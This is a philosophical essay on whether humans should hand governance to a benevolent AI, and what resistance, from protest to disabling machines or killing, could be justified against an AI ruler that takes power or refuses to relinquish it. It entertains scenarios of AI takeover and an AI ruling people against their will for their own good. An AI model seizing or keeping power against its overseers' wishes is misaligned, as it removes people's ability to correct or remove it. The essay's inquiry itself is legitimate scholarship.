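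Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that humans should give most high-stakes decisions to AI once it is good enough. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought.

He thinks AI could be more virtuous than people, more intelligent and much faster. Evolution shaped human character without regard to morality, whereas engineers can aim to build an AI that is compassionate and honest. A superintelligent AI could also answer hard factual questions, such as how to divide resources in space without a wasteful race for them, and respond to dangers that develop too quickly for any cabinet to handle. He doesn't think current models are ready, and says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is not coherent enough to be president. If it were, he would generally prefer its decisions to those of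 most presidents.

Adelstein wants an AI that reasons about ethics and changes its mind rather than preserving present human values. Nearly every past society did things that now seem monstrous, and he thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious moral error. If there are moral truths, he hopes the AI will find them and act on them. If there are none, it should look for a compromise. Suppose half of humanity would, after reflection, accept one moral theory, 30 per cent a second and 20 per cent a third. The AI would then decide as if it were a parliament with seats in those proportions.

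If humans stay in charge, he expects a future that nobody steers towards any moral goal. He guesses that this future would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise, and the compromise less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future. On these guesses, human rule would lose more than 99 per cent of the value that could have been achieved. They reflect his belief that future technology could support vast numbers of happy minds, and that people left to themselves would not create them.

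Before humans hand over most decisions, he would look for six things:

1. There is strong evidence that the AI is not hiding aims of its own.
2. It wants to find out what is morally right and has the philosophical skill to do so.
3. It is willing to revise its values when it meets good arguments.
4. Its preferences are otherwise stable, unlike those of current models.
5. It is intelligent enough for the decisions it receives, and far more intelligent than humans before it receives most of them.
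6. It has made lower-stakes decisions well, such as running a company, and has spent some time advising humans on high-stakes ones.

A ruler could satisfy all six conditions and still be impossible to remove, since an AI that listens to arguments doesn't have to obey anyone. Adelstein does say an early handoff should ideally be reversible, through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention, but in that case humans would keep the final say.

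He also considers the objection that handoff would disenfranchise people, as even a kind dictator does. One of his replies is that if disenfranchisement is a serious wrong, a morally wise AI would know this and govern lightly. A critic could use this reply against the benevolent ruler, which leaves people no power at all. Either it has a good reason for doing so, or it is less wise about disenfranchisement than about running hospitals.

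Adelstein also suggests a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system and AI decides what happens in the rest of the universe. Few people would resist this, because people like Dorota have never had a say over other galaxies. But humans would still govern everything they have ever governed, so the compromise gives them no reason to accept an AI that rules the Earth.

His other replies do support such an AI. He argues that most future minds may be digital, and that human rule would deny them a say. Giving them political rights would be one way to hand over power, because they could eventually outnumber humans and make nearly all the decisions. He also finds it plausible that only the quality of political decisions matters, not who makes them. Few people object to denying children the vote, and nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which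 treatments scientists develop.

### Democracy as a tool

The philosopher Richard Arneson has argued for many years that a person has a right to a share of political power only to the extent that giving it to her produces the best results overall. He begins *Democracy is not intrinsically just* (Arneson 2004) with a line from Bertolt Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*, that things should belong to the people who are good for them, and applies it to political power. He thinks that being born in a country doesn't entitle someone to a vote, just as being born a duke doesn't entitle someone to rule.

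An instrumentalist of this kind can care about freedom and equality as well as comfort. In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, Arneson (2019) imagines a ruling party that allows no elections but protects free speech, freedom of conscience, fair trials and equal opportunity. He also imagines a leader with no rivals who uses his power to keep everyone else equal. The benevolent ruler may do well on both freedom and equality.

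In Arneson's main example, five strangers are in danger on a steep mountain slope and must rope themselves together to get down. Three are experienced climbers. The other two know nothing about mountains but want an equal vote on the route, since the decisions affect them equally. The experienced climbers refuse, and because they are stronger they get their way. Arneson sides with the experienced climbers, then changes the story to meet objections. If the snow is soft, so that a mistake would mean only broken bones or an extra night in the cold, he still thinks the novices have no right to a vote. He thinks the same if the mountain is so tall that the descent lasts the rest of their lives.

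In another version, the novices are free to untie themselves and go down alone. Arneson adds this to show that the experts are overruling the novices only to stop them from endangering the others, not for the novices' own good.

Nobody can leave the AI's rule. If Poland could leave and govern itself badly, harming only itself, the example would give the AI no reason to prevent it. So the example supports the AI's authority over decisions in which one group's mistakes would hurt another, but not over decisions that affect only one group, such as whether Gdańsk keeps a bus route.

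A broader version of the argument is that a benevolent superintelligence would make elections unnecessary. Elections remove bad rulers without bloodshed, tell officials what people want, and give officials a motive to care. A benevolent superintelligence would already know what people wanted and care about it, and nobody would need to remove it. A commenter on *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) makes the same point about the rule of law, arguing that people tie a government to fixed rules mainly because they don't fully trust it, and that fixed rules sometimes give results everyone regrets. The commenter asks why anyone would tie down a benevolent superintelligence instead of letting it do what is best each time. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and suggests that refusing to give control to a well-aligned AI could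 be a grave mistake, like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

However, instrumentalism doesn't give the AI a right to rule. Arneson rejects the inference from "these people know best" to "these people should govern". Experts might write better laws, but voting might make people more public-spirited and more willing to cooperate, so people could live better despite having worse laws. He supports democracy on instrumental grounds, although he wonders whether voters will accept the sacrifices needed to address climate change for the sake of future people and poor strangers. If the AI's rule made people as passive as Mill feared, an instrumentalist would count that against AI rule.

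Arneson also admits that nobody knows how to build a neutral test for moral competence, as opposed to general knowledge or skill in reasoning. This is a problem for Adelstein's second condition. He proposes asking professional philosophers whether they consider an AI better at philosophy than the best humans. An AI-written critique of Adelstein's essay, which a reader posted in the comments on Forethought's site, objects that philosophers who can't agree on the right answers have no way to check whether an AI has found them.

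Finally, people may have no duty to obey even the best government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy notes that one can think democracy better than the alternatives while denying that anyone must obey its decisions. Similarly, one can think the AI the better ruler while denying that anyone must obey it. If Dorota has no duty to obey it, she may perhaps ignore its rules when this harms nobody, but whether she may help to overthrow it is a separate question.

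### What voting could do that a perfect ruler could not

If democracy has some value besides its results, it must be something a perfect ruler would not provide, and consent is one candidate. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) considers a government that works out what people want from their data and acts on that instead of on votes, like the computer Multivac in some of Asimov's stories. Such a government might follow people's wishes more closely than a parliament does, but it could correctly predict that someone would agree to a tax without that person ever having agreed to it. The paper objects that political legitimacy is rooted in informed consent, which such tools can't supply.

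Adelstein could answer that it also matters what people would want if they thought harder. Someone about to drink poison has a reason not to, because she wouldn't want the drink if she knew more. But as the AI-written critique points out, telling her about the poison corrects a factual mistake without changing her aim of staying alive. Moral reflection may change a person's aims. It isn't obvious that Dorota has a reason to serve aims she would acquire only after a thousand years of philosophy, and it's even less obvious that anyone may impose them on her now.

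In a thesis at Central European University, Zsolt Kapelner argues that democracy is valuable because its citizens establish justice for one another as well as living under just laws. He considers this mutual service valuable in itself. When Dorota voted to keep the bus route, she did something for a neighbour who couldn't walk far. The AI may provide a better bus, but the neighbour's fellow citizens would no longer be the ones providing it. This value would disappear under even the best AI ruler, though it is harder to say how much it is worth. Dorota could still do her neighbour's shopping, and the neighbour would probably choose a cure for her arthritis over Dorota's civic concern.

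Equality provides a weaker objection to AI rule than one might expect. Arneson points out that, on Kolodny's view, citizens could be one another's equals even if none of them had any influence over politics. Thomas Christiano's standard is stricter. As Rost reports it, institutions must treat people as equals in ways that they can recognise. An AI that favours nobody might fail this standard if people can't follow its reasoning well enough to tell. But an AI that explained itself well might meet it, and the benevolent ruler did publish good reasons for moving Dorota's bus.

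Valentini, in *Justice, Disagreement, and Democracy*, argues that democracy's value depends on how deeply people disagree about justice. If their reasonable disagreement is "thin", democracy has instrumental value at most, but if it is "thick", justice itself requires democracy. She thinks thick disagreement is pervasive in real politics. An AI could settle many factual disputes, such as whether a tax would raise unemployment, but it could not end disagreement about what the rich owe the poor without changing people's minds for them. So if she is right, voting still has a use under a ruler that never makes a factual mistake.

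Adelstein might reply that an AI with a good record in ethics is still more likely to be right than a majority. He compares letting humans overrule AI to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, one of the best chess players in history. The veto would not improve Carlsen's play. But if the beginner is playing his own game, Carlsen has no right to move the pieces for him, however badly he is losing. One reader of Adelstein's essay makes a similar point by quoting the Chinese philosopher Chuang Tzu on a marsh pheasant that has to walk a hundred steps for a drink but doesn't want to live in a cage, even if it would be treated like a king there.

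The pheasant is a poor match for Dorota, who can go where she likes. The chess example fits better, but it depends on the game being the beginner's own. If his loss would hurt someone else, his right to play badly is much weaker.

### Benefits to the ruled and benefits to others

Dorota has the right to refuse a knee operation that would do her good. A people can plausibly refuse longer lives and higher incomes in the same way, if it would rather govern itself. But the comparison is imperfect, because a majority that votes to refuse the AI's medicine also refuses it for children with leukaemia and adults who voted the other way, and Dorota's right doesn't let her refuse an operation for somebody else.

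Arneson illustrates duties to others with a boat full of refugees that sinks near a crowded beach. The sunbathers must all help if they can do so at reasonable cost, and hugging one another or praying does not count as helping. Only a few people with lifeguard training can organise a rescue that saves everyone, so Arneson concludes that the others must follow their orders. The sunbathers could not excuse themselves by saying that they had always made their own decisions, and anyone who tied up the lifeguards to restore equality would be doing something terrible.

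The duty is stronger when the people who want to govern themselves are causing the harm. In 1861 the Confederate states claimed to be defending their self-government against Washington, and they used that self-government to hold about three and a half million people in slavery. Their claim gave them no right to fight off an army that would free the slaves. Adelstein thinks future humans might treat digital minds just as badly. He also notes that people barely consider wild animals' suffering when making decisions, and doubts they would care much if a superintelligence told them it was important. Farmed animals are a more immediate case, since humans kill tens of billions of them every year, many after short and miserable lives. If the AI ended this and restoring human rule would bring it back, resisters would have to count the animals' suffering against their cause, even if they hurt nobody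 in the fighting.

This seems to be the best argument for accepting the AI, because it doesn't depend on the stipulation that every human is better off. It would justify some AI authority even if humans were slightly worse off.

The need to protect animals and digital minds justifies only as much authority as that protection requires. The AI could close the worst farms, ban cruelty to digital minds and leave taxes, schools and buses to human parliaments. Dorota's school kitchen would lose its cheap pork, and her council would get its votes back. People with real power could use it to dismantle the protections, as happened in the American South. After federal troops withdrew in 1877, white state governments gradually took the vote away from most Black citizens. Protection may therefore have to last a long time and include courts and police, but it doesn't require an AI to choose orchestra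 conductors or bus routes.

Adelstein's own compromise would leave every known animal under human rule, since they all live in the solar system. He accepts that this would allow serious moral errors there. The compromise would not help pigs, though it would greatly benefit distant beings who may never exist.

Much of his case depends on how many such beings there could be. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, but warns readers not to take the number literally. He concludes that handoff could be expected to benefit at least billions of beings for every human who lost a say. Since a quadrillion is a million billion, this would hold even if the original figure were many thousands of times too high. He adds that it would be right to take away one person's vote to prevent a war that would wipe out a continent.

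The figure is speculative, however. Nobody knows whether a digital mind can feel anything, or whether anyone will want to create so many. A commenter on Forethought's site suggests that builders may prefer a few enormous minds, each of which might count for no more than hundreds or thousands of humans. Adelstein replies that if there is even a small chance of many digital minds, we should expect most minds to be digital. The arithmetic may be correct, but if a small chance multiplied by a very large number can outweigh people's political rights, it can outweigh their other rights too. People could then excuse almost anything by imagining a large enough population.

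The estimate also combines two kinds of minds with different claims. Digital workers whom humans created and abused would have a complaint, and protecting them could justify limiting what humans may do. But if humans chose not to create the trillions of happy minds that the AI would create, nobody would exist to complain. Some philosophers think that adding happy lives makes the world better, which is a reason to want such a future but a much weaker reason to take power from people who have harmed no one.

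### Voting to give up the vote

Suppose humanity votes, after years of honest debate, to put the AI in charge. Adelstein sees representative democracy as already a kind of handoff, since voters let others decide for them. In a podcast interview with Forethought's Fin Moorhouse, he discusses elected AI representatives, including a "President Claude". If voters could dismiss President Claude at the next election, they would still be governing themselves. A vote to make the transfer permanent is a harder case.

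Mill discussed a similar choice by one person in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that people should generally be free to make their own agreements, but that the law should not enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery. He argued that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person "should be free not to be free", because the reason for respecting the man's choices is his liberty, and by selling himself he gives up all future use of it.

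By the same reasoning, others should respect a people's vote because it is a way of governing itself, and a vote to permanently end self-government removes that reason. The vote would be an exercise of self-determination when it was held, but it would stop being one once people wanted to change their minds and couldn't.

Mill's argument is weaker against handoff than against slavery. A slave gives up control of nearly everything he does, while people under the AI would keep control of their private lives. People also make irrevocable choices that most of us accept, such as having a child or giving away a kidney. But Mill's argument shows that nobody may hold a man to a slavery contract, not that he does wrong by making it, and that conclusion seems to carry over. If humanity voted for the AI and remained content, the vote would be a good answer to a minority who wanted to fight. If most people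 later wanted their parliaments back, the AI could not justify refusing by citing the earlier vote.

Newfoundland, a self-governing dominion of the British Empire, came close to trying this when it was nearly bankrupt in 1933. Its legislature asked Britain to suspend the constitution, and from 1934 a governor and six commissioners appointed in London ran the country without elections. Britain had promised to restore self-government at the people's request once the country could support itself. In a referendum in June 1948, about 14 per cent of voters chose to keep the commission. The rest were divided between independence and joining Canada, and a majority chose Canada in a second vote the following month. Few people would say that Newfoundlanders lost their claim to self-rule in 1933. They stopped using it, and they could take it up again because Britain kept its promise.

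Moorhouse and Adelstein also discuss whether handoff should be reversible or whether people should "tie ourselves to the mast". The phrase comes from the story of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The story suggests a good reason for a temporary transfer of power, since people sometimes know in advance that they will panic or give in to temptation. But Ulysses told his crew to untie him once they had passed the island, so his example doesn't support a permanent transfer.

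### People born after the vote

Even a unanimous vote would exclude people not yet born. Rousseau wrote in *The Social Contract* (1762) that even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children, whose liberty belongs to them. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson tried to work out how long one generation's decisions could bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that about half of the adults alive at any time would be dead within 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that period.

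Jefferson's rule that laws should expire after 19 years is too strict. Everyone is born under laws that other people made, and renewing the criminal code that often would be exhausting. Inherited laws are tolerable because the people who inherit them can change them. A permanent handoff to an AI removes that power from everyone born afterwards. Adelstein compares handoff to the way each generation leaves the world to its children, who may not share its values. The comparison is useful against someone who wants to fix present values forever, but a permanent handoff would leave those children nothing to decide.

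A defender of the transfer might say that these later people have no complaint, since most of them would never have existed without it. A century of AI rule would change who met whom and when they had children, and the people who resulted would have excellent lives. This shows that the transfer did not make them worse off, but it could still have wronged them. Slavery wrongs a child born to enslaved parents even though she might never have existed if it had ended earlier.

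Refusing to hand power to the AI seems safer for later generations, because they could still choose to do it, whereas a permanent transfer would leave them no choice. Adelstein answers that humans have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, so it isn't obvious that starting with humans in charge is less risky. He has a point if delay would let a few governments or companies fix the future irreversibly. Delay would also harm people who don't live to benefit from their grandchildren's freedom to choose, such as a woman who dies in 2060 of a disease that the AI could have cured.

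These costs may justify an early transfer of power, but they don't justify making it permanent. An AI that took power in an emergency could cure the same diseases while keeping schools of government open, letting people practise on real decisions and asking each generation whether it wanted AI rule to continue. The AI would have a reason to refuse these conditions only if its work required permanent power, and Adelstein gives no argument that a benevolent AI's work would.

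## Which forms of resistance could be justified, and who may choose them

Suppose the AI refuses all these conditions. It will not train people to govern, and it will never ask a later generation whether it should stay. People who object could write to newspapers, set up their own councils, disable the ruler's machines or kill its engineers. Whether humanity may resist depends on which of these means it uses, since a reason that justifies writing a letter may fall far short of justifying a killing.

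### The means ranked by what they cost other people

| Means | Who bears most of the cost | What a reductivist requires | What a collectivist requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest and refusal | The people who take part | That nobody who relies on them comes to serious harm | The same |
| Separate human institutions | The people who join | That members join freely and can leave | The same, and preferably a community with a common life to keep up |
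| Disabling machines | People who depend on the machines | That each resister's right to a share in self-rule is important enough to justify the disruption | That the community's claim to rule itself is important enough |
| Force that kills people | The dead and their families | A vital interest, or enough lesser wrongs to make the targets liable to be killed | That the community's self-rule is worth killing for, and worth the innocent deaths |

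Protest is easy to justify because it takes almost nothing from anyone. Refusal burdens other people only if they rely on the person who refuses. Dorota may decline to advise the ruler or to answer its surveys. But if she and every other school cook stopped work, children would go hungry, and the cooks would need a reason that outweighed this.

Building separate institutions can achieve more than protest. In the 1990s, after Serbia ended Kosovo's autonomy, Kosovo's Albanians ran their own schools and clinics, many in private houses, and paid for them with a voluntary tax. People under the AI could elect councils whose decisions bound only those who joined. A reductivist would see little in this beyond freedom of association, but a collectivist would value it more, because people who had run such councils for years would be more like a political community than humanity is now.

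Disabling an AI ruler's machines interferes with the ruler and may affect people who never agreed to take part. The ruler's kindness does not rule it out. In *Justifying Harm*, Rodin (2011) imagines a financial representative who is about to make a trade that will bring his client a risk-free gain, though she has told him not to. Rodin thinks she may inflict some harm to stop him, even if her only reason is bloody-mindedness. The representative is liable to some harm because he is violating her right, even though she benefits. If people have a right to a share in government, they may perhaps use minor force to defend it against a ruler who makes them better off. But patients and passengers who depend on the machines have violated nobody's rights, so any harm to them needs a separate justification.

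Killing does by far the most harm, and reductivists have one argument for it that does not depend on any one vital interest alone. In *Proportionality and Just Cause*, McMahan (2014) describes a government that restricts religion, censors the press, bans strikes and rallies, forces some people into jobs, rigs elections, makes mass arrests and gives dissenters short prison sentences. He supposes that none of these wrongs alone would make members of the government liable to be killed. Each member might still be liable to some harm for each wrong, and together these harms could be as bad as death. The benevolent ruler does only one thing of this kind, denying people any say in government. That denial is more complete than a rigged election, but there are no other wrongs to add to it.

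Lang goes further than most in *Against the Odds*, his essay on Ukraine. He thinks that killing one saboteur would be justified if the alternative were the permanent abolition of democracy. This may be right about somebody who is deliberately abolishing it, but Lang's argument would not cover people who merely voted for the AI, or the bystanders whose deaths Lazar expects in any real war. Rodin doubts that a citizen would be liable to be killed even for voting for a sheriff because the sheriff had promised to kill the mayor. Lang also says that a larger conflict multiplies the deaths as well as the votes at stake.

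### A ruler that cannot be wronged and a ruler that means well

If the ruler is a machine with no feelings or interests, it is not a moral patient, a being that others can wrong. It has no rights to forfeit by its conduct, so narrow proportionality doesn't apply to it. Destroying a thousand of its servers is no worse than destroying one, apart from the effects on people. Those effects must still satisfy wide proportionality, and resisters must choose the means that is least bad for everyone else.

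An AI ruler that makes no real choices might not wrong anybody. *Enforcement Rights Against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion* classes an intrusion on someone's rights as neither just nor unjust if it involves no autonomous choice, as when a baby intrudes. Any wrong in such an AI's rule would belong to the people who installed it or keep it running. But this hardly affects whether others may switch it off, just as people may stop a runaway trolley without first showing that it acted wrongly.

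If the ruler is a moral patient, deleting it might be as serious as killing a person, and the ruler sincerely believes it is doing good. On the culpability account, it is not liable to any harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people find this account too strict, because it would also forbid a pedestrian to defend herself against a careful driver whose car has gone out of control. *In defense of no one* (Bowen 2025) quotes two philosophers whose views do not require blame. Thomson holds that a person lacks a right not to be killed if, unless he is killed, he will violate someone else's right not to be killed. Jonathan Quong holds that liability depends on whether a person treats others as if they lacked rights against the harms he might impose. On Quong's view, a ruler that acted as if nobody had a right to a share in government might be liable, even if it was kind.

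A person can be liable to some harm without being liable to be killed. McMahan thinks that someone who is only minimally responsible for threatening a fairly minor wrong cannot normally be liable to much more harm than he would otherwise cause. So a well-meaning AI might be liable to be removed from power but not to be killed. If it were not responsible for its actions at all, McMahan would say it could not be liable, and resisters would need a lesser-evil justification for harming it.

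Resisters may also be able to pause an AI so that someone could later restart it unharmed, an option they rarely have against human attackers. If so, pausing it would be more like anaesthetising it than killing it, and the necessity requirement would forbid deleting it.

The number of AIs might matter too. Rodin discusses an example of McMahan's in which 500 soldiers are wrongly holding ten innocent people prisoner, and the only way to free them is to kill all the soldiers. This seems wrong. McMahan's explanation is that each soldier is responsible for too little of the imprisonment to be liable to be killed. Rodin thinks each soldier is liable, but that freeing ten people doesn't justify 500 deaths. McMahan has since accepted a limit of this kind, which he calls proportionality in the aggregate. On either explanation, it would be harder to justify deleting a government of a million conscious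 AIs than deleting a single conscious AI.

### Defending a right that something else overrides

So far, the AI's takeover has been a wrong that resisters might prevent or undo. But suppose that human governments were about to start a nuclear war, and the AI could stop them only by taking power. The takeover would then be justified as the lesser evil. People would still have a right to govern themselves, but it would be overridden, and it isn't obvious that they would be justified in fighting for it.

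In *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners*, McMahan imagines five airmen fighting in a just war to protect civilians in a distant country. Their bombing of a military target on the border will save 100 innocent people who cannot be saved any other way. The explosion will also throw debris into a neutral country and kill all five inhabitants of a small village. The villagers have done nothing to lose their right to life, but McMahan assumes that saving the 100 justifies infringing it. He asks whether the villagers, who have an anti-aircraft gun, may shoot the bomber down.

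Most people McMahan has discussed the case with say yes, and he once defended that answer. He now thinks the reasons weigh against it on balance, though he says his arguments are not decisive. The villagers can't claim to be choosing the lesser evil, because they would be killing five people to save five and leaving another 100 to die. They would have to show that the airmen were liable, or that people have a special permission to put their own lives first.

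Rodin argues that the airmen can be liable even though they are justified. Suppose a woman has a duty to give money to Oxfam, and doing so overdraws her account. She still owes the bank the money, even though morality required the donation. Likewise, the villagers can say that they keep their right to life despite the airmen's good reasons. However, Rodin thinks the villagers might still be wrong to shoot, because of the 100 people. He and McMahan disagree about whether shooting would wrong the airmen, but they may agree about what the villagers ought to do.

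The case offers little support for killing to end the AI's rule. The villagers are defending their lives, while people under the AI are defending a share in government, and many of them are alive only because the AI prevented the war. If the villagers may not shoot, people under the AI may not kill either, and even if they may, it doesn't follow that anyone may kill for the lesser right to a share in government.

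McMahan also mentions the Soviet Union's 1939 war with Finland. The Soviet Union wanted a strip of Finnish territory to defend Leningrad against a German attack, and offered a larger area of its own land in exchange. Finland refused and the Soviet Union invaded. More than a million civilians later died in the German siege of the city, so the fear was well founded. Yet almost everyone outside the Soviet Union admired the Finns for fighting, and McMahan suggests that people would think them justified even if the Soviet Union had a compelling lesser-evil justification. This is closer to a fight for self-rule than the villagers' case is. But unlike people under a benevolent AI ruler, the Finns faced an army that was killing them and had good reason to doubt that Stalin would be satisfied with the strip he had asked for.

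Resistance that kills nobody is easier to defend. Suppose the villagers have no gun but can jam the bomber's doors by remote control. They would have no duty to give up their own lives to save the 100 civilians, and McMahan thinks it seems a short step from there to saying that they needn't let the airmen take their lives for the same purpose. He compares them to a man trapped on a side track. A bystander is about to divert a runaway trolley towards him to save five other people, and the man can jam the switch. If he would have no duty to divert the trolley towards himself, it seems he may also stop the bystander from doing it.

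By the same reasoning, people might be allowed to disable an AI's machines even if the AI was justified in taking power. But the trapped man would die if he did nothing. If all he stood to lose was his vote, few people would let him jam the switch and leave five people to die.

An emergency also overrides the right only as far as it requires. Preventing a nuclear war might justify taking control of the missiles, and perhaps of the armies, but it would not justify abolishing Dorota's council. People could resist that part of the takeover as an ordinary violation of their rights.

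### A million lives a year

Suppose the AI's medical care saves a million people a year who would have died under human government, and this care would end if people removed the AI. Suppose also that human doctors would take ten years to catch up, with the number of extra deaths each year falling steadily to zero. Removing the AI would then cause about five million extra deaths. Finally, suppose the fighting itself would kill 10,000 people who were not liable to be killed.

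On McMahan's definition, an act harms someone if it is worse for her that it happens than that it doesn't. By this definition, resisters could not deny harming the five million on the grounds that these people would have died anyway if the AI had never come. The right comparison is with what would happen if the AI stayed.

The resisters would do better to argue that they would be preventing a rescue, not killing anyone. McMahan illustrates the difference with two examples. In the first, the victim of a murderous attack can stop the attacker only with a grenade that would also kill two bystanders, and is not permitted to use it. In the second, the victim can kill the attacker without endangering bystanders, but the attacker is a surgeon who is due to perform two operations the next day that nobody else can do, and both patients will die without them. McMahan thinks the victim may kill the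 surgeon, although two innocent people would die in either case.

If the deaths from lost care count as killings, the resisters have to justify 5,010,000 deaths, or about one for every 1,600 people alive. The injection that Steinhoff compared with a war for political freedom killed one patient in 10,000, and the patients had good reason to want it. The resistance carries about six times that risk, and many of the people who bear it would rather keep the AI. The resistance therefore seems disproportionate unless a share in self-rule is worth nearly as much as a life.

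If the deaths count as prevented rescues, they weigh less than killings, though nobody knows how much less. If each counts for a tenth of a killing, the total is equivalent to 510,000 killings. If each counts for a hundredth, the total falls to 60,000, and deaths from lost care still account for five-sixths of it. The resisters therefore can't ignore the patients, even though the total depends heavily on the distinction between killing and preventing a rescue.

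Self-defence is also easier to justify in the surgeon example than resistance is in the AI case. The woman is saving her own life from a surgeon who is trying to murder her. Rodin would say that the patients who need the surgeon do not affect whether he is liable, but do count towards whether killing him is the lesser evil. The AI's patients would count in the same way, and there are far more of them.

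Not all of the five million are in the same position, either. A stranger who switches off a patient's ventilator kills her, even if the hospital supplied the ventilator for free. Someone who will fall ill in six years and never receive a drug is more like the surgeon's patients. Destroying machines that are keeping people alive is therefore worse than stopping the AI before anyone depends on it. Resistance would do the least harm during the takeover, while the old hospitals were still open.

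It also matters why the care would end. If the AI could keep treating patients after losing power but refused, it would be leaving them to die, which a benevolent ruler would not do. The deaths are unavoidable only if the AI cannot provide the care without governing, and supplying a cancer drug does not seem to require control of Gdańsk's bus routes. The loss of a million lives is therefore a strong objection to destroying the AI, but a much weaker one to removing its political power and leaving it in charge of the hospitals.

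### Fighting against the odds

Even a proportionate cause may not justify a hopeless war. Just war theory requires a reasonable prospect of success, which Lang takes to mean a chance that is not very low. He admits that this can sound like siding with bullies, since resistance becomes harder to justify as the aggressor gets stronger. We also admire people who stand up to attackers they can't beat.

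Lang answers that a war is not like a boxing match, because a government orders its soldiers to fight and should not waste their lives. Civilians will die as well, and a war that the defenders are bound to lose may kill more of them. He concludes that nothing in principle stops Ukraine from resisting Russia, but that its leaders must take the expected deaths into account.

His reasons apply less to people who risk only themselves, who don't have to expect success before joining a march, for example. The more harm resisters would do to others, the better their chances need to be, and armed resisters would have very poor chances against an AI more capable than any government. Rodin adds that if an act of defence has no prospect of preventing, delaying or reducing a harm, it is hard to see how anyone could be liable to be harmed by that act. Killing an engineer would probably fail this test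 if the ruler repairs all damage immediately.

The resisters also face a problem that Ukraine does not, because their victory would end the medical care, while a Ukrainian victory would end the killing. With one chance in a hundred of winning, they could expect to cause 10,000 deaths in the fighting and, on average, another 50,000 from lost care. With an even chance, the expected deaths from lost care would rise to 2.5 million. Better odds would therefore make their sacrifice less futile but increase the danger to everyone else.

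### When most people welcome the ruler

Suppose that 80 per cent of people are glad that the AI rules them and 20 per cent want it gone. Parry (2025), in *Intervention and Consent*, points out that whether it is wrong to interfere in people's lives generally depends on whether they consent. This counts against both the AI, which governs 1.6 billion people against their will, and the resisters, who would take away a government that 6.4 billion people want.

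Many philosophers think it is wrong to defend someone who clearly and competently refuses to be defended. Groups are a less obvious case because their members may disagree. Parry (2017), in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*, says that most who have considered the question treat consent as only a very weak constraint on defending a group. He argues for a much stronger constraint, under which a single member's refusal can sometimes make it wrong to defend the group.

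People who are content under the AI's rule don't have a veto over every form of resistance. If nine out of ten hostages want to escape and the tenth does not, rescuers can surely free the nine, provided that they don't endanger the tenth. His refusal matters much more if the only way to free the others is to blow up the building. Resistance to the AI could be like either rescue. A separate council for dissenters would leave everyone else alone, whereas destroying the AI would change the government of all eight billion people and put many of them in danger.

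Refusal also affects what the resisters can count as a benefit. Dorota's neighbour, whose arthritis the AI has cured, does not want her vote back, so the resisters can hardly use its return to justify somebody's death. They can count what 1.6 billion people would gain, but must weigh it against the risks to everyone.

A majority content with the AI's rule can't accept it on the minority's behalf, because each person can give up only her own claim to a share in government.

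If the claim belongs to humanity as a whole, as collectivists might say to avoid this problem, somebody has to decide whether humanity will press it, and a minority has no obvious authority to do so. Like Walzer, Lang thinks that popular support may matter, as long as people have adequate information about their chances. The AI leaves the press free, so the resisters can't easily dismiss its supporters as ignorant. If the resisters fight for humanity against the wishes of most humans, they are claiming to know better than other people how those people should be governed, which is what they object to in the AI.

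Even with majority support, resisters would owe something to those who disagreed. Bowen argues in *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent* that even if enough people consent to make a humanitarian war permissible, the refusal of others still affects how the intervening side may fight it. In the AI case, this would give resisters a reason to choose methods that mainly put themselves at risk. For instance, they could give up their own medical care before doing anything that might interrupt a neighbour's.

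### A territory for dissenters

If the AI's rule wrongs the people who reject it, but ending it for everyone would wrong many who want it, the two groups could live under different governments. Human institutions would make the laws in the dissenters' territory, and the AI would govern everywhere else. This would divide the Earth along the lines of Adelstein's division of the universe.

Switzerland drew a border in a similar way. In 1974 the people of the Jura region voted to leave the canton of Bern and form their own, which was established in 1979. Before then, three southern districts voted to stay in Bern, and some villages along the new border voted on which canton to join. The votes did not satisfy everyone, and the town of Moutier moved from Bern to Jura after another referendum in 2021, but far more people ended up with the government they wanted than if the whole region had gone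 to one canton.

If the AI offered dissenters a territory where they could govern themselves, the necessity requirement would make war very hard to justify. Defenders must use the morally best means to their end, and the dissenters could have self-government without killing anyone. They might reply that they want self-rule for all humanity. McMahan's account of necessity compares means to the same end, so it does not strictly rule out a war for this larger end. But the larger end includes giving self-government to billions of people who have refused it, so the dissenters could no longer describe the whole war as self-defence.

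Leaving would also cause problems. Hardly any habitable land is empty, and some people already living in the dissenters' chosen territory would prefer to be ruled by the AI. Expelling these people would treat them worse than the AI had treated the dissenters. Holding votes district by district would reduce the problem but not remove it, because even Dorota's street might be divided. Collectivists would also object that a Pole who had to leave Gdańsk to vote would regain a share in government but lose the community she wanted to govern with.

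Children in the territory would not have chosen human government. Their parents may prefer it, but that doesn't entitle them to keep a child with leukaemia from a cure across the border. A fair arrangement would let anyone leave and let patients use the AI's hospitals, so that the dissenters need not deprive anyone of the care that saves a million lives a year. The AI might also keep the power to prevent slavery or the worst cruelty to animals inside the territory, for the same reason it could insist on these protections anywhere else.

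A republican would still object that the dissenters governed themselves only because the AI allowed it. The AI could take the territory back whenever it liked, so even with their own parliament, they would be in the same position as a kindly master's slave. They could reasonably demand safeguards, such as control of their own power supply, but they would have a much weaker case for attacking an AI that had left them alone.

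If the AI refused to let the dissenters secede, its position would be harder to defend, because it could not claim to be protecting its contented subjects, who would keep everything they had. Unless it could show that a self-governing territory would endanger others, it would be ruling the dissenters against their will only for their own good. They could then justifiably set up their institutions without permission and disable the machines that enforced the AI's laws on them, as long as they kept the hospitals and power stations that other people relied on working.
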